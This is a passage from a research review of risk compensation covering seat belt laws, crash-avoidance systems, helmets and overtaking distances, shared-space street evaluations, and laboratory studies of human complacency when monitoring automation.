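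Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Non-occupant deaths did not rise in the main models, but they did in some alternative versions. For example, when the researchers gave populous states more weight, non-occupant deaths increased in three out of four versions after states moved to the stricter type of law. A modest offset is therefore still possible.

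Direct observation of drivers also provides little evidence that seat belts make people drive much less carefully. When Newfoundland enforced a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Researchers measured speed, following distance and two kinds of risky behavior at intersections, and compared the changes with those in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. The changes were similar, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways. In a 1994 experiment, however, people drove faster and less carefully when they wore a belt.

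### Why offset shares are hard to estimate

Most research on seat belts uses crash tests or police reports of crashes, and neither can reveal an offset. Suppose a belt halves the chance of dying in a crash, but belted drivers crash twice as often. The data on people who crash would show a 50% lower risk of death with belts, but the number of deaths would stay the same. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, raise this objection even to studies that compare belted and unbelted people in the same car. That comparison holds the severity of the crash constant but does not measure whether the belt made the crash more likely.

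Maheshri and Winston point out that crash-based studies estimate a 40 to 60% reduction in deaths, while studies of whole populations estimate about 10%. They think this gap shows how much researchers overestimate benefits when they look only at crashes and ignore changes in behavior. They acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but this difference matters more than they acknowledge.

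Only some people start wearing a seat belt because of a belt law. Cohen and Einav estimate that the stricter laws raised belt use by 22 percentage points. If use rises from 30% to 52%, and a belt reduces the wearer's risk of death by 45%, occupant deaths should fall by about 11% with no change in driving. The limited rise in belt use, rather than compensation, therefore explains most of the gap between 45% and 10%.

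Anderson and colleagues' estimates of 5 to 9% still fall short of 11%. If compensation explained the entire shortfall, the offset share would be about 20% to 56%. But Cohen and Einav note that cautious people are more likely to obey belt laws. These people have fewer serious crashes, so buckling up saves fewer of them. States also had a reason to exaggerate belt use, because higher figures could bring them federal money. Both problems would make a law look less effective than expected even if nobody drove differently.

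When people choose their own equipment, the bias can go either way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2010 that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash. If careful riders are more willing to pay for these brakes, part of the difference is due to the riders, and this could hide any extra risks that riders take because they have the brakes. The comparison would instead understate the brakes' benefit if reckless riders buy them to protect themselves from their own habits.

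National trends don't solve the problem either. Maheshri and Winston note that American belt use rose from roughly 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023 while road deaths fell by only about 2%, which they consider more consistent with the smaller estimates. But the number of deaths also depends on how much people drive. In their own study of Texas, for example, Maheshri and Winston attribute a 19.5% rise in deaths between 2010 and 2018 largely to a 20% increase in miles driven.

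### Crash-avoidance systems

*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) studies driver-assistance systems, which warn drivers or act for them to prevent a crash. They include automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane-departure warnings. The paper links every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to police accident reports, so its data include vehicles that never crashed.

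Carmakers often introduce such systems on expensive versions of a model first. The top version of the Acura MDX, for example, got them in model year 2015, the middle version in 2018, and the basic version not at all during the study. The researchers compared versions of the same model before and after the change, which avoids comparing buyers of completely different cars. The method still assumes that people who bought the top version in 2015 were similar to those who had bought it the year before. The researchers found only small differences in age, income and most other characteristics.

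The systems reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14% and multi-vehicle accidents by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. For fatal multi-vehicle accidents, the estimated effect was close to zero, but the uncertainty range ran from a 22% decrease to a 28% increase.

These results include whatever drivers did in response. If some of them texted more because the car would brake for them, any resulting accidents have already reduced the measured benefit. The study is therefore strong evidence that drivers did not cancel the overall benefit, but it does not estimate how much of the benefit they offset. Winston and Maheshri were probably aware that drivers might compensate, because their 2006 study with Fred Mannering had found that riskier driving appeared to offset the effectiveness of early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

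Calculating an offset share from the Texas results would require knowing how many accidents the systems would have prevented if people had driven as before. Suppose they would have prevented 40% of rear-end collisions and no other accidents. If rear-end collisions made up 30% of accidents between vehicles, the expected reduction would be 12%, and the observed 11% would imply an offset share of 8%. If they made up 50%, the expected reduction would be 20%, and the offset share would be 45%.

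MITRE, an American research organization, reports that vehicles with automatic emergency braking have up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. This figure comes from real drivers who may have changed their behavior, so it can't be used as the benefit to expect if drivers behaved as before.

### Drivers overtaking cyclists

Seat belts and better brakes mostly affect how carefully their users act, but a predictable machine can also make bystanders more or less careful. The closest parallel in road safety research is an experiment on whether drivers leave less room for a cyclist who wears a helmet.

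The psychologist Ian Walker rode a bicycle with hidden sensors through Salisbury and Bristol, with and without a helmet. He recorded 2,355 vehicles overtaking him and reported in 2007 that they came 8.5 cm closer on average when he wore the helmet, with typical passing distances of 1.2 to 1.3 meters. Walker suggested that drivers saw less risk in passing a helmeted rider. Some drivers also believe that helmeted cyclists behave more predictably, so drivers may have taken less care because they thought they could predict what he would do.

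In *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, Olivier and Walter (2013) reanalyzed Walker's data and found that part of the difference came from his distance from the kerb. Drivers left more room when he rode close to the kerb, and he did so more often without the helmet. At 25 cm from the kerb, he recorded 426 passes without a helmet and 244 with one. After adjusting for his position, the size of the vehicle and the city, Olivier and Walter put the effect of the helmet at 5.8 cm.

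They also asked whether the helmet led to more dangerously close passes, defined as those under 1 meter. Such passes made up 5.2% of the total with a helmet and 4.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result depended on the cutoff distance. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that passes below the stated distance were more common with a helmet.

| Passes closer than | Adjusted odds ratio, helmet versus no helmet | 95% confidence interval |
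|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1.01 | 0.33–3.11 |
| 1.0 m | 1.13 | 0.76–1.68 |
| 1.5 m | 1.21 | 1.02–1.44 |
| 2.0 m | 1.46 | 1.13–1.89 |

Walker and Robinson replied in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2018) that Olivier and Walter had answered a different question in their reanalysis. They argued that sorting passes into close and not close discarded information and left too little data to detect an effect. Walker and Robinson preferred the 1.5 meter limit that Spain and Germany use, at which the difference is significant.

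Both sides are partly right. The title of Olivier and Walter's paper claims too much, because only about 110 passes were closer than 1 meter, and the data are compatible both with no effect on such passes and with odds two thirds higher. Olivier and Walter were also wrong to argue that Walker's large sample increased the risk of a false positive, though a large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. But they have a good case that the difference Walker found matters little in practice, since most of it occurred among vehicles that left plenty of room, and nobody has shown that it led to more collisions.

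Reanalysis also can't rule out that Walker, the only rider, rode differently without noticing, since he knew when he was wearing the helmet. For example, if he moved his head more when bareheaded, drivers may have expected him to turn and given him more room.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports a similar response to other people's protection. People kept a shorter distance from someone wearing a mask, but this compensation was at best partial.

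### When people compensate

Studies of the same safety device can produce different results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of Israeli police records, reviews research in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and other research in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. Compensation evidently depends on the circumstances. In 1997, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* noted that researchers knew little about which features of a safety measure cause it.

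Hedlund proposed an index of such features in 2000. Its conditions are that people know the measure is there, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research center, includes the index in its review of how road users adapt.

People seem to need to know about a safety measure before they respond to it, and Evans found no measurable response to changes that road users couldn't see. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a laboratory result that contradicts this. Participants wore an eye tracker attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and were told that the headgear was there only for eye tracking. Those in the helmet took more risks on a laboratory task that a helmet could not make safer. Gamble and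 Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. This is weak evidence about traffic, where the risks are physical and people have had time to get used to their equipment.

The evidence that drivers follow more closely with anti-lock brakes is stronger than the evidence that they drive dangerously because of seat belts. This may be partly because drivers can feel better brakes whenever they stop hard, and learn that they can leave less room. A belt doesn't change how the car handles, and most people never find out in a crash how well it works. Experience with equipment also seems to matter. Regular helmet wearers ride more slowly without a helmet, while people who don't usually wear one ride at the same speed either way. The 2006 study also found an offset for early airbags, which doesn't fit the pattern because drivers rarely experience an airbag working.

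People also need something to gain from being less careful. A taxi driver who brakes later can finish a trip sooner. A driver who passes closer to a cyclist may avoid waiting for a gap in oncoming traffic, but often gains nothing. This could be why the helmet made so little difference.

A driverless car that always yields meets all four conditions for a pedestrian who wants to cross. The pedestrian can recognize the car, sees it stop at every encounter, saves time by going first and is free to step out. An emergency braking system works out of sight and rarely intervenes, so drivers have few chances to learn how much they can rely on it. The favorable results from Texas are therefore a poor guide to how pedestrians will behave around a car they can see yielding every day.

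The four conditions predict that people will respond, but not how much harm will follow. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist mainly endangers the cyclist, while a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car risks their own life and so has a stronger reason to make sure the car is stopping. A person who approves a machine's decisions about somebody else is like the driver, with less to lose from a mistake. If that person can see that the machine is usually right and saves time by not checking, all four conditions are met, and no fear of injury keeps them careful.

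## Before-and-after studies of streets with fewer rules and markings

If people take less care when they feel protected, removing some of the protection should make them more careful. The Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman tried this in the 1990s and early 2000s by removing signs and other road equipment in more than 100 towns and villages in the Netherlands, according to Global Cycling Network's *Anarchy, utopia, and failure*. His approach became known as shared space, a street design that removes kerbs, signs and markings so that road users must negotiate with one another.

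### Monderman's reasoning

Monderman thought that the more rules a street has, the more "people's sense of personal responsibility dwindles". Without a green light to watch, a driver has to watch the people. Gerlach, Methorst and colleagues explain in *Sinn und Unsinn von Shared Space* that the designers deliberately unsettle road users. When nobody is sure who has priority, people are supposed to rely on ordinary politeness to decide who goes first.

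Uncertainty is meant to slow drivers down enough that they can negotiate with the people around them, and a collision at low speed also does less harm. Fryslân, the province where Monderman worked, led a European project that tested shared space in seven places between 2004 and 2008. Fryslân Province's *Shared Space Final Evaluation and Results* (2008) puts the critical speed at around 30 km/h and links it to people's ability to communicate by gestures and eye contact.

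Monderman wanted shared space only in squares and shopping streets, connected by a network of ordinary fast roads. The project's publications distinguish people who linger in a square, whose movements are largely unpredictable, from fast traffic, which is mostly predictable because everyone follows the same rules. Monderman also thought drivers would accept low speeds only over short stretches.

Removing traffic lights and kerbs should make a street more dangerous if everybody behaves as before. The street becomes safer only if people's extra care more than cancels the added danger, which means an offset share above 100%. Most research on seat belts and crash-avoidance systems points to much smaller responses. But a larger response is plausible here because everybody can see that a street has lost its signs, and drivers can slow down at once.

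### Crash counts in Drachten and Haren

Gerlach and colleagues list the recorded crashes at three Dutch sites before and after their redesign. Two are busy junctions in Drachten. Laweiplein is a square with about 18,000 vehicles a day, and the junction of De Drift, Torenstraat and the Kaden has about 15,000. The third site is Rijksstraatweg, a shopping street in Haren with about 8,000. The averages below leave out the year of construction.

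| Site | Crashes per year before | Crashes per year after | Injury crashes before | Injury crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laweiplein | 10.3 (1997–2000) | 3.4 (2002–2006) | 8 in 4 years | 2 in 5 years |
| De Drift/Torenstraat/Kaden | 5.0 (1994–1997) | 4.6 (1999–2006) | 1 in 4 years | 9 in 8 years |
| Haren | 13.3 (1997–2002) | 5.7 (2004–2006) | 10 in 6 years | 0 in 3 years |

Crashes fell by about two thirds at Laweiplein, by more than half in Haren and hardly at all at De Drift. None of the sites had a serious-injury crash after the redesign. The towns chose these places mainly because they were ugly, and none was a crash black spot. This makes the figures somewhat more trustworthy, because a place chosen after an unusually bad run of crashes tends to have fewer crashes afterwards even if nobody changes anything.

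Laweiplein is the best-known example of shared space, but it can't show whether uncertainty makes streets safer, because the engineers replaced its traffic lights with a roundabout when they removed the signs. Roundabouts prevent many serious crashes on their own, since vehicles enter them slowly and nobody can run a red light at speed or turn left across oncoming traffic.

SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, studied intersections that had been converted to roundabouts and found 47% fewer crashes and 71% fewer casualties, after correcting for the general trend. At Laweiplein's earlier rate, a 47% reduction would have left about 27 crashes in the five years after the redesign, compared with the 17 that occurred. A 71% reduction would have left about three injury crashes, compared with the actual two. The roundabout could therefore explain nearly all of the drop in injury crashes and most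 of the drop in crashes overall. The gap of ten crashes could be due to chance or to the general trend in Dutch road safety, since the Laweiplein counts are not corrected for it.

Laweiplein is also less "shared" than its reputation. Cars keep to their own lanes, and only cyclists and pedestrians mix freely. All four approaches have pedestrian crossings about 30 meters from the roundabout.

The junction at De Drift is a better test of Monderman's idea because the engineers removed its traffic lights without building a roundabout. In the middle of the junction, nothing separates the roadway from the space for pedestrians, and the only general rule is that traffic from the right goes first. If Monderman was right, crashes should have fallen there. The total barely changed, and injury crashes, most of them involving cyclists, became more frequent. That increase could be due to chance. If the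 redesign had made no difference, ten injury crashes scattered at random over these twelve years would leave one or none in the first four years about 10% of the time.

Gerlach and colleagues observed that drivers going straight on at De Drift often still took priority as they had before the redesign, although the new rule did not give it to them. Other drivers usually let them. This unwritten rule was part of the reason the junction could handle so much traffic, but it also made gaps harder to judge for the roughly 7,000 cyclists who use the junction every day.

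The figures for Haren are the most favorable. If ten injury crashes were scattered at random over nine years, the chance that none would fall in the last three is only about 2%. But the town also removed almost all parking from the street, and Gerlach and colleagues suggest that better sightlines contributed to the decline. A driver who can see a child approaching from far away can more easily predict what the child will do. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from making people more predictable to one another, which is the opposite of Monderman's explanation.

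A survey of 46 German traffic experts who visited all three sites fits this reading. The experts said their sense of safety depended on how easily they could see and understand a street, particularly in Haren. Many found De Drift "rather chaotic", and only five called it especially safe for drivers, compared with 27 for the Laweiplein roundabout. De Drift felt the most uncertain and was also the only site without a clear drop in crashes. This is weak evidence, since it comes from three sites and a short visit.

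The share of surveyed residents who called Laweiplein unsafe rose from 30% before the redesign to 45% afterwards, and from 38% to 47% among older people. Supporters of shared space can take this as a sign that the design works, since it is meant to make people feel less safe and so act more carefully. But people who had become uncomfortable without becoming more careful would probably give the same answers.

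SWOV's more recent *Is Shared Space a safe solution for pedestrians and cyclists?* concludes that nobody has scientifically established whether such streets are safer for pedestrians and cyclists than conventional ones. Transport Scotland's *Appendix A*, a 2019 literature review, describes the evidence on crashes as mixed.

### Near misses before and after

Crashes are so rare on a single street that researchers may wait years for a clear result. They can collect data faster by counting conflicts, which are near-collisions.

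Kaparias and colleagues studied Exhibition Road, a street of museums in London, before and after the local authorities rebuilt it as shared space. Orsini, Batista and colleagues (2023) summarize this research in *Before-after safety analysis of a shared space implementation*. Kaparias and colleagues sorted conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles into four grades of severity, based on the time left before a collision and a judgment of how sharply someone had to brake or swerve. Conflict rates generally decreased after the redevelopment. They later analyzed the gaps in traffic that pedestrians accepted and found that pedestrians had become more comfortable and confident around vehicles.

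This is the most encouraging result for shared space. If pedestrians became bolder and conflicts still declined, drivers were probably taking more care. But a drop in traffic could also have reduced conflicts, and the severity grades depend partly on an observer's judgment.

Orsini and colleagues wanted a method that did not rely on such judgments and could estimate crash risk from conflicts. They filmed a street on one day before it was converted to shared space and on one day after, and used software to extract each road user's path from the video.

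The simplest measure of a near miss is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction. It ignores those who would narrowly miss each other. For example, if a car will reach the point where their paths cross in two seconds and a pedestrian will reach it in three, they are not on a collision course, but a slight change of pace could put them on one. Another common measure is the time that actually passes between the first road user leaving that point and the second arriving. This can make a dangerous encounter look harmless, because a driver who brakes hard and waits will arrive long after the pedestrian has gone.

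Orsini and colleagues instead used the time until the second of the two would reach the crossing point (three seconds in the example). They recalculated it throughout each encounter and kept the lowest value. If the two are on a collision course, this measure equals the time until they would collide.

Finally, the researchers estimated how often such encounters would end in a crash. They treated crashes as the extreme end of the same range of events as near misses. They fitted a Lomax distribution to the near misses they had observed and used it to calculate the probability of a crash, which they had not observed. Engineers estimate the height of a rare flood from a shorter record of ordinary high water in much the same way.

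The estimated crash risk was significantly lower after the conversion, and the changes in road users' speeds and movements were consistent with this. But the study compared only one day of video from before the conversion with one day from after. Weather, traffic volume or a nearby event could have made those two days differ, and extrapolating from near misses to crashes magnifies any such difference. Orsini and colleagues present the street as a test bed for the method.

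Conflict counts also share the weakness that Adams saw in accident counts, because they leave out pedestrians who are afraid to cross or who take another route.

### Who took the extra care

A collision usually requires both people to fail to avoid it. As a rough model, suppose that they fail independently:

collisions = encounters × chance that the driver fails × chance that the pedestrian fails.

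Halving any of the three factors halves the number of collisions. The crash record would therefore be the same if only drivers became twice as careful, if only pedestrians did, or if half of the pedestrians stayed away. Monderman's argument was about drivers, so researchers have to watch who gives way to find out whether drivers changed.

Moody and Melia, in *Shared space*, studied pedestrians at Elwick Square in Ashford, England. The square opened in 2008 on a former one-way ring road and won several national awards. It has a level surface with almost no markings, a speed limit of 20 mph and about 11,000 vehicles a day. In early 2011 the researchers filmed 281 pedestrian movements, 179 of which were across the roadway or at its informal crossings.

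Pedestrians gave way first in 72% of their conflicts with vehicles. Some drivers then stopped, but in 52% of conflicts the pedestrian waited until the traffic had passed. Even at the informal "courtesy crossings", which most pedestrians treated like zebra crossings, drivers gave way first in only 37% of conflicts. People walked around the edge of the square in 56% of crossing movements and ran in 17%.

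Moody and Melia also interviewed 144 pedestrians. Of these, 72% sometimes worried about sharing the square with traffic, and 78% thought they had less priority than vehicles. Among those who remembered the old layout, 80% had felt safer in it. More women than men felt anxious (91% compared with 58%). Some people said they had avoided the square for a time, and one parent no longer let a child walk to school alone.

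The uncertainty in Ashford made people careful, but much of the care came from pedestrians. Drivers may have become more careful too, but the researchers did not measure vehicle speeds and had no video of the old layout, so they could not compare how often drivers gave way before and after the change. Pedestrians' memories of feeling safer under the old layout may also partly reflect a dislike of change. Even so, half of the conflicts ended with the pedestrian waiting for the cars to pass, which makes it hard to call the square shared.

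A larger British study suggests that Ashford was not unusual. The consultancy MVA examined ten shared space sites for the Department for Transport, and at most of them pedestrians gave way more often than drivers did. Drivers gave way more often where there were fewer vehicles or more pedestrians. The same pattern may explain why, as Gerlach and colleagues report, pedestrians in the German town of Bocholt tend to take priority on a street where cars legally have it. That street carries fewer than 1,000 vehicles a day and cuts across a crowded market square.

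Who has to be careful therefore depends heavily on how many pedestrians and cars there are. A lone driver in a crowd has to find a way through it, while a lone pedestrian facing a stream of cars has to wait for a gap. This is still true when the markings are removed, and the relative numbers may matter more then, because a traffic light at least guarantees the pedestrian a turn.

MVA also scored each site on how thoroughly its designers had removed kerbs, crossings and markings, and found lower vehicle speeds at sites with higher scores. In its 2011 guidance, the government told councils that removing demarcation tends to reduce speeds. Moody and Melia object that the causation may run the other way, since engineers may be more willing to remove markings where traffic is already slow. MVA also left out other features that slow traffic, such as narrower or curved roadways.

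The findings from the Dutch sites are more mixed. At Laweiplein, drivers and cyclists accounted for most of the increase in people calling the square unsafe, while pedestrians' answers did not change. Monderman would have wanted this result, although only about a tenth of the respondents were pedestrians. But in a bachelor's thesis on Laweiplein and Haren, Faber found that pedestrians were the only road users who adapted their behavior to how safe they felt. Rob Methorst, who co-wrote the study with the Dutch crash counts, put it more bluntly in an earlier paper, *Shared Space: Safe or Dangerous?* (2007), calling shared space a compromise that leaves pedestrians and cyclists worse off.

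The extra care may not last, whoever takes it. Moody and Melia ask whether people's unease would fade if such streets became normal, and whether collisions would then increase. An Australian review, also called *Shared Space*, raises the same possibility for drivers, who may be taking care only because the street is unfamiliar.

The Dutch crash counts are inconclusive. If novelty had kept people careful, the first year should have been the safest. But Laweiplein had ten crashes in its first full year after the redesign, as many as before, and seven in the next four years combined. That drop is too large to be chance, and people may have needed time to get used to the new layout. Crashes increased at the other two sites. In Haren the count went from four to six to seven, and at De Drift it averaged 4.0 in the first four years and 5.3 in the next four, but both increases are small enough to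 be chance. Drivers' behavior at De Drift is more informative, because they had settled on a rule of their own.

### Blind pedestrians and the return of demarcation

A blind person can't negotiate by eye contact, and may rely on a kerb to find the edge of the roadway and on a signal-controlled crossing to know when the traffic has stopped. Removing both creates more uncertainty for sighted people, but may leave a blind person without the information needed to use the street at all.

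Transport Scotland's review found a significant number of studies in which people with impaired mobility avoided shared spaces, and most of these reports came from visually impaired people. This avoidance can make a street's safety record look better than it is.

Other disabled people can benefit from the same design. Gerlach and colleagues saw unusually many wheelchair users in Drachten and Haren. None had obvious difficulty, because a level surface has no kerbs to climb. In MVA's interviews, visually impaired people preferred raised kerbs, while people with other disabilities preferred a flat surface. Researchers still disagree about kerbs, but Transport Scotland's review found a consensus that a street without kerbs needs another detectable boundary between vehicles and pedestrians. Areas reserved for pedestrians also have wide support as a compromise.

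In the Netherlands, residents at De Drift had already asked for marked pedestrian crossings, and the town had added them along with tactile strips for blind people. In Haren, 90% of those surveyed wanted a clearly marked route for cyclists.

In July 2018 the British government asked local councils to pause new shared space schemes with a level surface. It later clarified that the pause applied to busy places such as high streets and town centers, not quiet residential streets. It also withdrew its 2011 guidance and promised to update it. The Department for Transport then joined the Scottish authorities in commissioning research on how to make busy streets usable for everyone, including the 2019 review. The objections behind the pause were mainly about access. Crash statistics had not shown shared space to be either more dangerous or safer.

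Recent evidence from Ireland suggests that most people, not only blind people, prefer clear boundaries. Fox, Timmons and Lunn, in *Perceptions of safety, fairness and risk in road spaces shared by pedestrians* (2026), ran an online experiment with 1,600 adults. According to ESRI (2026), the Irish research institute where they work, the sample was nationally representative and the experiment used images of six places in Dublin. Each participant saw either the existing layout of a place or an AI-generated version with changes such as bollards, better signs or clearer lanes. They rated how safe and fair it looked, how often people would give way and how likely an injury would be.

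Marking out the space clearly and removing things that blocked the view improved ratings among pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. These changes worked at least as well for people who worried more about traveling. Warnings about fines had mixed effects.

The experiment covered crossings, bus stops, cycle lanes and roundabouts, most of which differ from Monderman's open squares. It also measured people's impressions of pictures. Monderman would not have been surprised that people feel safer with clear boundaries, since he claimed that this feeling makes them careless. To test that claim, researchers would have to build both versions and observe how people behave in them. The results still matter to anyone who wants more people to walk or cycle, because a street that frightens people away can't achieve this even if it has few crashes.

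### What transfers to machines

Monderman made the setting of shared space uncertain for everyone, but he did not ask any driver to behave erratically. The design depends on each person making their intentions clear by slowing down, making eye contact or waving someone across. Shared space therefore does not show that a machine should be less predictable so that people stay alert around it.

In Drachten and Haren, other people found cyclists' movements hard to foresee because no markings showed where the cyclists would go. Gerlach and colleagues noticed that many cyclists signaled their turns by hand. This response to the uncertainty made them more predictable and made up for some of the missing information.

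A driverless car that yielded only sometimes, without showing when it would, would make this kind of negotiation harder. Pedestrians would have a reason to be careful but no way to tell what the car was about to do. The results from Ashford suggest that many would wait or go another way. A car that always yielded would instead give pedestrians the advantage, since those who recognized it would no longer have to negotiate with it.

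Low speed is the other condition that may not carry over. A driver who feels unsure in a shared street can slow down, which gives everyone more time and makes any collision less severe. Someone who supervises an automated system may be unable to slow it down. If it processes a thousand cases an hour, doubt about the next case may make the supervisor more anxious without giving them more time to check it.

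Supporters of shared space accept such limits. Planetizen's *How Shared Space Challenges Conventional Thinking about Transportation Design* defends Monderman's streets but calls the same approach disastrous for freeways and airport runways, where people need order and predictability. Pilots can't rely on eye contact to tell whether another plane will stay off the runway.

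## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation

In a laboratory, researchers can decide when a machine fails and count how many of its failures the supervisor catches. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) used a simulated flight to compare automation that failed at a steady rate with automation that had periods of high and low reliability. This experiment is the most direct test of predictability in this field because the researchers changed the automation's consistency while keeping its average reliability the same.

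### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had described the main experiment a year earlier in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, did three tasks at once on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target in the center of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. A program handled the third task, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every 10 minutes, a pointer shifted from its normal position. Usually the program detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

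In the constant condition, the program caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every 10-minute block for half of these participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. In the varying condition, it switched between these two levels every 10 minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions and knew that the program was not completely reliable. The researchers turned it off for the last 20 minutes, so that participants had to catch every fault themselves.

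The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first 10 minutes, but they did in each of the eleven blocks that followed. People in the varying condition were soon catching more than 80% of the program's failures, while the rate in the constant condition stayed low. When participants did the gauge task by hand, they caught over 70% of faults, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). After the program stopped working altogether, people in the constant condition improved but still caught fewer faults than people in the varying condition.

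In the 1993 paper, which covers 40 people in two experiments, the gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability changed.

### Consistency or frequent failures

The program's average reliability was about 72% in both conditions, but nobody in the constant condition worked with a program with that average reliability. Before the researchers turned the program off, everyone in the varying condition faced 45 failures, while half of the participants in the constant condition faced 20 and the other half faced 70.

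Parasuraman and colleagues rejected the explanation that frequent failures alone could keep people alert. If it were right, the half of the constant condition that faced 70 failures should have done better than the half that faced 45, but both performed about equally badly.

A replication with 24 new participants weakens that argument. People with constant high reliability again caught the fewest failures, but those with constant low reliability now did clearly better. In low-reliability blocks, people in the varying condition had no significant advantage over those with constant low reliability. They had a large advantage only in the high-reliability blocks. This could mean that changing reliability keeps people alert, or that people who have just seen seven failures in 10 minutes keep looking for more. The replication had only six people in each of its four groups, too few to show which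 explanation is right. Neither experiment included a group with a constant reliability of 72%, which would have helped.

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes another replication, from 1997, which placed the gauges in the center of the screen. People still missed more failures when reliability was constant, so the gauges' earlier position at the side of the screen was not the only reason people overlooked them. But the constant program was 87.5% reliable, while the variable one alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. The constant program was therefore also more reliable on average, and either difference could explain the result.

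The variation in the original experiment also followed a strict 10-minute pattern, so anyone who noticed it could have predicted when the program would get worse. Within a block, though, the faults came at irregular times in both conditions, and participants could not foresee which ones the program would miss. The experiment therefore compared a steady failure rate with a changing one, and individual failures were equally hard to predict in both. This is closer to comparing a tool that works equally well every week with one that has bad weeks than to comparing a car that always yields with one that yields at random.

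### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people can form an impression without much thought and then stop questioning it. If so, people whose automation stayed the same in every block would settle early on a view of it, while those whose automation changed would keep an open mind. The same effect should appear in people who have no other task, but the experiment with only the gauges didn't find it. That evidence isn't conclusive, because participants caught nearly every failure, which left little room for a difference to appear.

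The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives attention the central role in complacency. When manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention, people tend to favor the manual tasks. In the simulated flight, this may be because neglecting the joystick task causes immediate, visible errors, while the program usually handles gauge faults without help. Even if the program misses a fault, the pointer returns to normal after 10 seconds, so a person who rarely looks gets few reminders to look more often. Merritt and colleagues cite several eye-tracking studies that support this account, in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task.

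If attention is the problem, telling people to be careful may help no more than practice does. The review found that neither training nor instructions prevented a related problem, automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook something because the aid did not flag it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals.

Explaining each piece of advice seems a more promising remedy, because it could make checking easier. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A program recommended one of the vehicles, and its information was accurate in either 65% or 90% of missions. Some participants also saw how the program had calculated its scores, including which hazards it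 had factored in.

The extra explanation stopped people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable program, but not from accepting bad advice from the more reliable one. This fits the attention account, because people can use an explanation to catch an error only if they read it. All participants received feedback after every mission and could earn a performance bonus, so they had the information and a reason to correct their habits.

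### Mind wandering and time on task

If reliable automation frees attention, people with no other task might use it to daydream. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) expected this in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*. Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory watched an autopilot steer a simulated drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of cases in one session of about 50 minutes and in 7% of cases in another. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking.

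The participants trusted the better autopilot more and found it less demanding to supervise, but their minds did not wander significantly more often with it. Thoughts unrelated to the task did become more common over time, rising from 30% of answers in the first 10 minutes to 47% in the last 10.

The participants had only one task, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the link between reliability and complacency. On the attention account, reliability should make little difference when people have nothing else to do, as in the 1993 experiment with only the gauges. The participants also had to click a button each time the autopilot started or finished a maneuver, which gave them a regular reason to look at the screen. A study of 16 people could also easily miss a moderate difference. The study is good evidence that a reliable machine doesn't automatically make its supervisor's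 mind wander, but it provides little evidence about whether supervisors with other work to do catch fewer failures.

Molloy and Parasuraman found a similar effect of time when the automation failed only once. In *Monitoring automated system single failure vigilance and task complexity effects*, one group did all three flight tasks, a second only watched for engine malfunctions, and a third did a simple visual detection task. In the first group, more people caught the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than if it came in the last 10. The same was true of the third group, which had no other task competing for attention.

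Some of the decline in vigilance therefore comes from watching for a long time for something that rarely happens. A less predictable machine would not necessarily prevent this. Because the automation fails only once, the experiment is more realistic than those in which it fails every few minutes, but it yields only one observation per person.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, objected that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because even a person who divides attention as well as possible among several tasks will miss some failures.

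A person who checks the more reliable program less often may simply be looking where they will catch the most failures. A fault stays visible on the gauges for 10 seconds, so someone who glances at them every 20 seconds will catch half of the program's failures, even if they never misread a pointer. Glancing every 10 seconds would catch them all, but would take 30 extra glances per 10 minutes. Those extra glances catch an average of one additional failure with the more reliable program and 3.5 with the less reliable one.

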